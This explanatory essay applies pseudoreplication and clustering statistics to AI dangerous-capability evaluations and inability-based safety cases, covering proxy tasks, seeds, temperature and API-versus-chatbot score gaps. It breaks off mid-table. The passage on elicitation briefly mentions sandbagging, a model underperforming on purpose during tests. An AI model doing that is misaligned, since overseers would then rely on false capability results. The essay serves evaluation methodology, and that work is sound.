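# Is one trained AI model a single experimental unit? Pseudoreplication and claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

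## What is pseudoreplication, and what does a claim of inability assert?

Pseudoreplication is the statistical error of counting many measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of many independent things. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert coined the term in 1984 for a mistake he repeatedly found in field experiments. Medical statisticians call a closely related mistake the unit-of-analysis error. Statistical formulas narrow the margin of error as the number of observations grows, on the assumption that the observations are independent. In both fields, a researcher who enters five hundred observations that carry only as much information as thirty independent ones therefore gets a margin that is much too narrow, and the calculation does not reveal the mistake.

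Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now base serious decisions on tests that seem open to the same criticism. Before releasing a model, a company wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for these activities. If the model keeps failing, the company may conclude that the model lacks the ability. But all of those failures came from the same model. Whether Hurlbert's warning applies depends on what counts as an experimental unit and on what a claim of inability means.

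### Leaves on a lake bottom

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gives the example of an ecologist who wants to know how fast maple leaves rot on a lake bottom under one metre of water. The ecologist fills eight small nylon-net bags with leaves, sets them down together at one spot on the one-metre depth line, collects them a month later and averages the loss of organic matter. Hurlbert thought this satisfactory for estimating the rate at that spot. The average is a poor basis for any statement about the whole depth line, because bags from one spot can't show how the rate varies along the line.

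Now suppose the question is whether leaves rot at different rates at one metre and at ten. In Hurlbert's example, the ecologist puts eight bags at a single spot on each depth line, runs a significance test and finds a difference. The test is legitimate, but it has detected a difference between two spots, one at each depth. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and data from one spot per depth cannot rule that out. To compare the depths, the ecologist has to spread the eight bags along each line, with one at each of eight places, two at each of four, or four at each of two, so that the data include the variation from place to place.

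An experimental unit is the smallest thing that a researcher independently samples or treats. When the bags are scattered singly, the units are the eight locations on each line. Hurlbert regarded the bags themselves as measuring instruments. A replicate is another independent unit of the kind that the claim generalises over, so eight bags in one heap give eight readings of one unit.

Hurlbert defined pseudoreplication as testing for treatment effects with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the estimate of chance variation against which a test judges a difference. The scatter among neighbouring bags is the right error term for comparing two spots but not two depths, so the same test on the same sixteen bags supports a claim about the spots but not one about the depths. Hurlbert used the word for a combination of design and analysis that does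 not suit the hypothesis. He also noted that a researcher can often replicate at several levels of a study, and that replication at many of them is optional or superfluous. A significance test, however, usually requires replication at one level or more.

That level depends on the target population, meaning everything the claim is supposed to cover, tested or not. In studies that only take measurements, such as the leaf-bag study, Hurlbert traced many cases of pseudoreplication to sampling a smaller space than the hypothesis covers. In experiments that impose a treatment, the typical cause is applying a treatment to only one unit. Fish physiologists, for instance, often kept a single tank at each temperature. If a little formaldehyde gets into one tank, it reaches every fish there, and its effect looks like an effect of temperature. Solving this takes more tanks at each temperature, because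 any fish added to the same tank would be exposed too.

Hurlbert measured how common the error was by reviewing 156 papers reporting 176 experimental field studies, all published since 1960 and most of them in the late 1970s. He checked whether the researchers had replicated their treatments and whether they had used inferential statistics. He found pseudoreplication in 48 studies, which was 27% of the total and 48% of the 101 studies that used inferential statistics. Another 34 studies had neither replicated treatments nor statistical tests, and Hurlbert did not count them as pseudoreplication. The rate was 10% in work on freshwater plankton, where experiments are easy to repeat, and 50% in work on small mammals, where they are not. He called the sample representative though not random, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but it is believable that researchers skip replication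 where it is hard to do.

### Clinics and patients

Medical statisticians have a way to calculate sample sizes between the two that Hurlbert's example suggests, the number of leaf bags and the number of places.

In cluster-randomized trials, researchers randomly assign whole groups of people to a treatment. One trial described in *Cluster randomised trials in the medical literature* tested whether counselling by family doctors gets inactive patients to exercise. The researchers randomly assigned entire practices to counselling or usual care, so all patients in a practice were assigned to the same treatment. Patients of one practice tend to resemble one another because they share doctors and neighbourhoods, so a second patient from the same practice adds less new information than a patient from somewhere else. Chaplin and Dwan (2023) warn in *Cluster-randomized controlled trials* that if analysts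 ignore this and treat patients as individually randomized, the confidence intervals will be too narrow and the p-values too small.

The size of the problem depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. It equals the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. ρ is 0 if practices differ no more than chance would make them, and 1 if all patients within a practice have the same outcome but practices differ.

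A short calculation turns ρ into a penalty. Let each patient's outcome have variance σ², and take the average over m patients from one clinic. With independent patients, the variance of that average would be σ²/m. Correlated patients add a covariance of ρσ² for every ordered pair, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs. The variance of the average becomes

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of patients by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

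Real values of ρ in medicine are mostly small. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, estimated it for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 practices in and around Vermont. The median was 0.0185. The highest value, 0.288, belonged to whether a patient had had a creatinine test (a check on the kidneys) on time, which makes sense, since it is the practice that orders the test. Here is what those values would do to an imaginary trial with 10 clinics and 50 patients in each, 500 patients in all:

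| Intraclass correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clinic makes no difference) | 1 | 500 |
| 0.0185 (the Vermont median) | 1.9 | 262 |
| 0.288 (the Vermont maximum) | 15.1 | 33 |
| 1 (patients of a clinic are identical) | 50 | 10 |

Even the tiny median correlation reduces the effective sample size by almost half. At the maximum correlation, recruiting another 50 patients in each of the ten clinics would raise the effective sample size only from 33 to 34, while recruiting ten more clinics of the original size would double it to 66. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, therefore advise adding clusters rather than enlarging existing ones when researchers have the choice. With k clinics, the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, however many patients each clinic enrols.

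Estimating ρ requires at least two clusters, because data from a single clinic can't show how clinics differ. A researcher with five hundred patients from one clinic can apply the formula only by using a value of ρ from elsewhere.

### What an inability claim asserts

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers begin with a training recipe, which consists of an architecture, data, code and settings. A training run is one execution of that recipe, and it yields one artifact, a trained model with fixed weights. A number called the seed determines the random choices in each run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A different seed would produce a different artifact from the same recipe.

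A trained model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a list of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Because of this randomness, two attempts (sampled tries by the model) at the same task can go differently. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. Elicitation is all the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance, through better prompts, better scaffolds, more computation, or fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task).

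Safety cases set out the argument from failed tests to safety most fully. They are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and the aviation, nuclear and railway industries already rely on them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make into four families. The developer can argue that safeguards will contain the system, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, that trustworthy AI advisers have vouched for it, or that it could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The last is an inability claim, and it must hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) words the claim as "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used".

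That claim is sweeping, and testers cannot check it directly, since they will not build a bioweapon to find out whether a model can help build one. In the argument Clymer and colleagues lay out, a red team (testers who play the attacker) first works out strategies by which people or the AI system itself could cause the disaster. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises chosen so that a system that cannot do them could not carry out the strategies either. A proxy for bioweapon development might be scoring above 50% on a set of relevant questions. For an AI system spreading and earning money on its own across the internet, a proxy might be opening an account on an online labour market with a web browser. The argument then requires the system to fail the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning.

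The developer still has to defend several further premises:

- fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has;
- the system will not acquire the ability later, as it learns or as people modify it;
- the red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real attackers, that it has not missed an easy one.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. In its example risk scenario, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxies are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Scoring is simple because the solver either retrieves the string or doesn't. Experts or baseline experiments set a threshold, and the model passes the safety test if it cannot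 lift the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Goemans and colleagues treated adequate elicitation as a separate claim. It can fail because testers did not try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The effort required depends on the attacker in the scenario, and modest effort may be enough if the attackers are amateurs. Under the most demanding standard, testers should keep revising prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the obviously spurious failures disappear and further work brings little improvement.

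Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder than showing that it has one. Clymer and colleagues point out that to show the ability is present, a developer need only demonstrate the model succeeding on a range of proxy tasks. To show that it is absent, the developer has to argue from the methods that testers tried to all the methods that someone else might try. The failed attempts support only the step in that argument about the proxy tasks. Running more of them would not support the claim that the proxies were well chosen or that the red team was competent.

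Few evaluators state all of this explicitly, but they rely on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes it as the implicit argument behind every use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute considers it a good argument for weak systems and a worse one as test results approach the danger thresholds. The 2026 models are much closer to those thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests before release, Anthropic acknowledges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It made the same distinction three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. So inability claims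 are still made, but they are narrower and tied to a particular level of harm. Full safety cases are still some way off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats them as an aspiration.

### When nothing happens n times

Suppose, then, that a model has failed every attempt at a proxy task. How much does the number of attempts tell us?

The standard answer comes from medicine, where researchers often have to interpret a trial in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the bound for n independent patients, and it carries over word for word to n independent attempts. Let p be the chance of success on any one attempt. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

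(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true success rate were any higher than this, the probability of n failures in a row would be below 5%. The value is therefore a 95% upper confidence bound on p. Since ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten failures give an upper bound of 26%, a hundred give 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%.

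The bound never reaches zero, and for small samples it is high. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and all seven keep their hearing, the researchers can conclude little more than that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%, with 90% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in a trial because those side effects may still exist.

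*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. If a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 clean results to keep the risk of wrongly certifying it below 5%, as the formula above shows. Kaur adds that the trials must be approximately independent, and that the rate depends on the model and on how testers elicit the behaviour, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these testing choices can change the rate even if the model's weights stay the same.

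As with the leaf bags, the question is whether the observations are independent. In the cisplatin example, n counts patients, each with a separate body and history. In a test of one AI model, n counts attempts that all come from a single set of weights, and researchers disagree on how to treat them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, says that a million data packets from one run of a network simulation, with one seed, are one experimental unit observed a million times. It says the usual unit in simulation studies is the seed. By the same reasoning, a language model's whole training run would be one unit, and each attempt by the resulting model would be a repeated observation of that unit, like a packet.

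Psychologists who give questionnaires to language models face the same problem. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing single responses as though each came from an independent participant. The unit in this workflow depends on the study's design. It is the model when researchers compare several models, and the prompt condition when they vary the prompts given to one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) allows that repeated answers, each started afresh with the same prompt and settings, may be independent draws from that model's output distribution. They are still not independent in the way that answers from different people are.

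So a tester who has recorded a thousand failed attempts by one model might have a sample of a thousand or a sample of one. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% for n = 1,000 and 95% for n = 1. Before choosing between them, the tester has to say whether the percentage is a share of attempts by this model or a share of models.

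## What is the experimental unit when only one model is tested?

Psychologists warn against counting a model's responses as separate people, but that doesn't settle what a single model counts as. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes its "ambiguous inferential status" as neither one participant whose answers a researcher can simply average nor a population of varied individuals. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, results from fewer than about five models apply only to those models. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin wrote both works, so they count as one opinion.

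The linguist Milička (2024) reaches a similar view in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, holding that repeated answers to one prompt are not independent trials because they all sample the same distribution. This is a weak reason, since repeated draws from a single distribution are a standard example of independence. However, such draws provide no evidence about any other distribution. Milička concludes that a researcher can "safely generalize" to the particular model under the same settings and similar prompts, which fits this reading.

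The analogy is strongest when copies of a model talk to each other. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, set up groups of eight copies of one model and gave each copy a private brief about dividing a public budget. In some groups the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they did not talk. Before and after, every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The answers in talking groups shifted by about 0.92 points more than those in silent groups, summed over five traits, in both budget scenarios tested.

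Each scenario had eight talking groups and five silent ones, so Zheng and colleagues based their main test on 13 groups rather than 104 copies. The design of the experiment makes this the right choice, because copies that talk influence one another. The size of the shift can't justify it, because an average change gives no estimate of ρ. Talking may not be the main cause of the shift. Copies that used the same number of calls to write to themselves shifted by about 0.7 points more than the silent ones, and the remaining difference between them and the talking copies was not statistically significant.

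In an ordinary capability test, the copies of the model don't interact. Each attempt starts from the same weights and carries nothing over from earlier attempts, so the attempts lack the shared history that made each of those groups a single unit.

### Four designs

Lin's workflow distinguishes the experimental unit from the unit of observation, which is a single response to a single item, and the unit of analysis, which is the level at which researchers draw a conclusion. A psychologist who queries several models 20 times each and averages the answers has 20 observations per model, but the unit of analysis is the model. The experimental unit depends on the design. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) states, "The estimand determines the unit of replication." An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate.

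Suppose a company wants to know what share of a certain kind of hacking challenge its model can solve, so it samples 200 challenges and runs the model on each. That share is an average over challenges, so the challenges are the units. Repeated attempts at one challenge make the measurement of that challenge more precise, just as more leaf bags at one spot on the lake bottom would for that spot. One model is enough here because the claim is only about that model. When few models are available, Lin recommends that researchers generalise over questions drawn from a defined population, not over models.

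If two models attempt the same challenges, the tester can take the difference between their scores on each challenge and again treat the challenges as the units. This supports the claim that one of these two models beats the other on challenges of this kind, but not that one company's models beat another's or that large models beat small ones. For those broader claims the models are the units, and the study has only one in each group, just as the fish physiologists had only one tank at each temperature.

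Even a fairly large panel of models is small by statistical standards. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models scenarios about cultural values and used the scenario as the unit when checking how stable their measurements were. They note that ranking models means treating the models as clusters, and that with 11 to 20 clusters, a significance test designed to produce false positives 5% of the time produces them 8% to 12% of the time.

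When researchers compare two training methods, the unit is the training run. A model's attempts all share the method that produced it, so ten thousand attempts by one model from each method still give only one run per method. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) defines its unit as "a training run from one initialization seed". It treats a run's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) as repeated measurements of that run. In one set of its experiments, the smaller models have three to five seeds per size and the larger ones have one to three, presumably because big runs cost more. Researchers who compare methods using one run each have to assume that running a recipe twice would give the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested that assumption and found it false.

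The unit changes again when the question is what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%).

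Here the participants are the units, because the researchers assigned the treatment person by person. Those with access to language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the trial produced tens of thousands of model responses, but these don't increase the sample size. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Narrowing that range would require more people, or tasks that more people can finish.

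### Why a file of weights differs from a pond

Hurlbert divided experiments into those that measure a system and those that manipulate one. In a measuring experiment, the researcher records properties at one or more points in space or time. In a manipulating experiment, the researcher gives different treatments to different units and can assign them at random. Running a model on a set of tasks is a measurement. Testing whether a new scaffold raises the model's score is a manipulation, which normally needs controls.

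Hurlbert explained that ecologists need control units mainly because living systems change over time. If a researcher fertilises a pond in May and finds more algae in June, the algae might have multiplied anyway, so the researcher needs another pond without fertiliser. But Hurlbert added that if researchers could be absolutely certain that a system would stay constant without the treatment, they could use measurements from before the treatment instead of a separate control.

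This exception is hypothetical for ecologists, but it nearly describes a model's weights. The weights do not age, and a tester who holds the file can check that Friday's copy is identical to Monday's. Instead of comparing before and after, the tester can also start two copies from the same state and have one attempt a task with the scaffold while the other attempts it without. A single patient cannot both take a drug and not take it at the same time. Milička also notes that an experimenter can clear a model's context between trials so that one trial does not affect the next, whereas people remember earlier trials.

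Hurlbert listed three things that replication guards against: random error introduced by the experimenter, variation among the units, and chance events during the experiment. Copies of one set of weights do not vary, so the second problem disappears as long as the claim is about those weights. Chance events still occur, since a web page may fail to load or a software tool may crash halfway through a task. But a tester can rerun the attempt from the same starting point, which a fish physiologist can't do after formaldehyde has contaminated the tank. Experimenter error remains a danger, because a bug in the scaffold, for example, affects every attempt no matter how many are run.

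Hurlbert also warned that researchers can always save work by assuming a source of confusion away, but their conclusion is then only as good as the assumption. The assumption of constancy is usually false for a pond, so ecologists should not rely on it, but AI testers have good reason to, because they can easily check that a weight file has not changed.

However, constancy doesn't make a claim apply more widely. In another of Hurlbert's examples, eight bags of oak leaves and eight of maple leaves are scattered at random within one small plot on the lake bottom. This design is enough to compare how fast the two species rot in that plot, but not along the whole depth line or in other lakes. Similarly, running one model with and without a scaffold shows what the scaffold does for that model. It doesn't show what the scaffold does for models in general, because that also depends on how it affects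 other models.

### Artifact and recipe

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) divides claims in the same way for BERT, a Google language model that is tiny by current standards. Thousands of research papers had examined BERT, mostly through a few published sets of weights. *The MultiBERTs* points out that conclusions from such papers apply to the artifact the researchers tested, but may not hold for the "procedure" that produced it, which roughly means the training recipe.

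To let others study the training procedure, they ran it 25 times, changing only the random seed, and published all 25 models. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

In their notation, L(s) is the expected score of the model that seed s produces, averaged over all the test questions that researchers might have asked. A claim about an artifact concerns L(s) for the one seed that produced it, while a claim about the procedure concerns θ, the average of L(s) over all possible seeds. The natural estimate of θ is the average score of the models that researchers have trained, which can differ from θ because the test has a limited number of questions and the study has a limited number of seeds.

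Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap measures both kinds of error together. It repeatedly draws seeds and test questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average score each time. The scatter of these averages shows how uncertain the original average is. With only one model, every draw returns the same seed, so the calculated variation between seeds is zero, whatever the true variation is. An analyst who accepted that zero would report a precise result about the training procedure after observing only one run of it.

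They also worked out how to test a change to a model, such as an extra stage of training. The tester applies the change to all 25 models and compares each altered model with an unaltered copy. This keeps the advantage of copying, since the two share a seed, and it also shows whether the change works across seeds or only on one artifact. This is like putting oak and maple bags side by side at 25 spots along the depth line.

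### Models missing from the sample

If a tester has scores from one model but knows that models from other runs of the same training recipe would have scored differently, should the margin of error account for that variation?

Economists face the same problem when their data come in groups, such as workers within states. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers have to consider how the sample was drawn, because resemblance within clusters doesn't settle whether to adjust. It objects to the habit, shared by many economists, of widening standard errors for clustering whenever it makes a difference, on the theory that caution does no harm. The usual adjustment assumes that the target population contains clusters that are missing from the sample.

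They demonstrated this with an artificial population of ten million units in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew about 100,000 units at random and estimated the effect, repeating this 10,000 times. Each sample included many units from all 100 clusters. The ordinary standard error was about 0.007, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The cluster-adjusted standard error was 0.051, roughly seven times as large, so its intervals were far too wide and contained the true effect almost every time.

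Which standard error is correct depends on the population the estimate is meant to describe. If the 100 clusters in the data had been randomly selected from 1,000, the wide, adjusted intervals would have been right and the narrow ones wrong.

The variance formula that Abadie and colleagues derived makes this explicit. It contains a term for how much the treatment effect differs between clusters, and it multiplies that term by

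1 − P_C,

where P_C is the probability that a cluster enters the sample, or in effect the share of clusters sampled. If the sample includes every cluster, P_C is 1 and the term vanishes. If the sample includes a handful out of a vast number, P_C is close to 0 and the term counts in full. The conventional adjustment always treats P_C as if it were 0.

We can treat each trained model as a cluster and its results on different tasks as the members. If a company tests the exact model it is about to release, it has sampled the only cluster its claim covers, so P_C is 1 and differences between models drop out of the margin of error. This holds even if ten million people use the model, because they all use the same weights. If a company claims that its recipe produces harmless models, the claim covers every model the recipe could produce, and P_C is practically 0. The same is true if a company trains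 a model further between testing and release, because the released model has different weights from the tested one.

Abadie and colleagues proved their theorem for large numbers of clusters, so it doesn't cover a study of one model, although the reasoning can still be used for one. For a simple average, however, survey statisticians have long used the same factor, called the finite population correction, which holds for a sample of any size, including one.

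The test results can't show which value of P_C is right. One model's passes and fails would be the same whether the company planned to ship that model or to throw it away and train another. With data from many clusters, an analyst can at least calculate whether an adjustment would change the standard error, but whether to make it depends on the sampling and on what the claim covers. A reader who wants to check a margin of error therefore has to know what the tester is claiming, and many test reports are vague about that.

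Clustering also matters when researchers assign a treatment to whole clusters. The term for this in the formula has no factor of 1 − P_C, so it remains even if the sample includes every cluster in the population. A training method is assigned this way, because everything a model does comes from the same training. A tester can, however, switch a scaffold on for some tasks and off for others with the same model.

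The trial by Hong and colleagues raises the question of unseen clusters in another form. Participants could use and switch between any of the models the trial offered from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the treatment was access to a set of models from mid-2025. Abadie and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine, in which patients receive care from different providers. They treat each patient's provider as given rather than averaging over all the providers the patient might have had. On the same reading, the confidence interval from the biology trial accounts for chance in which people took part but not for differences between these models and others. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the trial.

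### Two margins of error for one score

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A model solves 40% of 600 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. Another draw of 600 would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error from this sampling is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 600), or 2 percentage points. Suppose the testers also know from earlier work that scores vary between training runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 3 points.

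The standard error for the artifact is 2 points, because the 3 points are irrelevant to it. The standard error for the average of all models that the recipe could produce includes both sources of error. Independent errors add as squares, so it is √(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 44% for the artifact and from about 33% to 47% for the recipe's average.

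The company could also make an intermediate claim, about the average of two models it trained from the recipe when it tested only one. It has then sampled half the models, so the variance between runs counts for 9 × ½ = 4.5, and the standard error is √(4.5 + 4), or 2.9. A prediction about one particular untested model is less certain than any of these claims, because both the tested model and the untested one may differ from the recipe's average. Its standard error is √(9 + 9 + 4), or 4.7.

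| What the claim covers | Standard error, 600 tasks | Standard error, 2,400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The average of two trained models, one of them tested | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| The average of all models from the recipe | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| One other model from the recipe | 4.7 | 4.4 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error for the tested model but barely reduces the uncertainty in claims about other models. Only more training runs would reduce that uncertainty much. The testers in this example knew the 3-point figure from earlier work. Without such work, someone with a single model could calculate only the first row of the table and would have to guess at the rest.

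In its strictest form, an inability claim must hold after any modification of the model, which complicates the choice of row. Fine-tuned versions of the released model have different weights, so the claim covers them as additional artifacts. An average over these versions is not much use, because attackers would look for the one that works best rather than pick one at random.

### When the model is not as fixed as it looks

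The discussion so far has assumed that the tested model is the one people will use. That assumption is safe when testers have the model's weight file on their own computer, but most outside researchers don't. They send prompts to a company's servers, either through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests, or through the chat website that ordinary customers use. They rely on the company to say which model answers.

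Companies sometimes offer both dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay the same, and aliases, which always point to the latest version. Lin warns that "a model alias is not a stable replication anchor" and cites measurements showing that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. If a company updates the model during a study, the attempts come from two versions, though the researcher may believe they come from one. The remedy is to choose an exact version where the company allows it and to record that version and the date of every query.

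Zheng and colleagues repeated their experiment on five other models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For that model, the groups that talked ran under one of the provider's labels and the silent groups ran under another, and nobody recorded the exact versions. Any difference between the talking and silent DeepSeek groups could therefore come from a difference between two versions of the model. The main result came from a different model on the researchers' own servers, so this problem does not affect it.

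The gap can be larger between the API, where researchers do most of their testing, and the chat website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both channels to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks covering general knowledge and reasoning, social bias, and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Between March and May 2026, they sent each question through each channel five times, starting a new conversation each time and sending it to both channels within seconds.

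All seven systems scored higher through the API than through the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average. Repeated runs also agreed more often through the API, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8%. Some gaps on individual tests were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points higher through the API on the sycophancy test, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher on a test of common-sense reasoning. The systems' API and website rankings also differed, with a correlation that averaged only 0.52 across the benchmarks.

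Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by changing the API's settings. Adding approximate copies of the chat products' hidden instructions brought the consistency of the answers close to the website's level, but barely changed the accuracy gap, which averaged 6.4 points in either direction instead of 6.5. Changing the temperature did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning significantly affected it in only one of the tests.

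Their study can't show why the gap exists. The companies do not disclose which weights they use for a given request, so the website and the API may have been running different weights, or the same weights inside different software. A company can also send different customers to different variants of a model without telling them. In that case one product name covers several clusters, and a tester with a few accounts may have sampled only some of them.

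If models do better through the API, as they did on average here, a test that uses the API will tend to overstate what the chat product can do, which is the safer error for a claim of inability. But GPT 5.3 Instant did better through the website on the social-bias test, scoring 93.9% compared with 91.5% through the API. None of the nine benchmarks measured a dangerous capability. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also switched off tools such as web search in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to search. Real users leave those tools on, and a model that can search the web may well succeed at a task like finding a weakness in a power grid's software when the same weights without search would fail.

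## Are repeated attempts by the same model independent, and how does temperature change that?

Suppose someone takes one coin from a bag of weighted coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, and tosses it ten times. No toss affects the next, so the tosses are independent observations of that coin. But they are not independent observations of the bag, because if the first toss lands heads, the coin is probably one that favours heads, which makes heads more likely on the second toss too.

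Tasks are like the coins. Once a tester has fixed the weights, the prompt and the settings, the model has some chance p_i of solving task i. The software uses fresh random numbers for every attempt, so the attempts are independent given the task, which statisticians call conditional independence. A thousand attempts at one hacking challenge are therefore a thousand independent observations of the model's success rate on that challenge.

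If the claim covers a whole pool of tasks, however, attempts at the same task are correlated because they share its difficulty. To find out how strongly, pick a task at random and let the model attempt it twice. Given the task, both attempts succeed with probability p_i², so over the random choice of task they both succeed with probability E[p_i²], the average of p_i². Write p̄ for the average success rate. The covariance of the two results is then E[p_i²] − p̄², which is the variance of p_i across tasks. A single attempt succeeds with probability p̄, so its variance is p̄(1 − p̄). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

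ρ(T) = Var(p_i) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

This is the intraclass correlation again, with tasks in place of clinics. The T stands for temperature, because the success rates depend on it.

In real tests, ρ can be far larger than is typical in medicine. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts, at a requested temperature of 0.3. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 (median 0.74) under the more detailed prompt. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At the median ρ, a model's 495 attempts with one prompt provide about as much information about its performance on new problems of this kind as 125 independent attempts.

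Zhou and colleagues also calculated the confidence interval that an analyst would get by treating all 495 attempts as independent. This interval was typically half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. It was typically twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty between the problems as random variation.

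In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) sampled up to 50 answers per question but used the question as the unit of inference, reasoning that treating the answers as independent would inflate the sample size.

### Turning the correlation up and down

Before each token, a model assigns a score z_j to every token j in its vocabulary. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the standard rule, which divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities:

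P(j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. The odds are 9 to 1, and the rule raises them to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, so the likelier token's probability rises to 98.8%. At a temperature of 2, the odds become 3 to 1, and its probability falls to 75%. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%, and at zero the software always picks it.

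If nothing else varies, every attempt at a task then produces the same text, so each p_i is either 0 or 1. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so E[p_i²] equals p̄, the variance of p_i equals p̄(1 − p̄), and ρ equals 1. The formula is undefined only if the model solves every task or none, because it then divides zero by zero. A tester whose model has failed every attempt similarly cannot estimate ρ, because the results don't vary.

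In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, which have the same mix of difficulty as the pool they come from. At temperature zero, it always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other eight. At a higher temperature, it solves each of the first two half the time and each of the other eight one time in eight.

| | Temperature zero | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
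| Success rate on two tasks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success rate on eight tasks | 0 | 0.125 |
| Average success rate | 20% | 20% |
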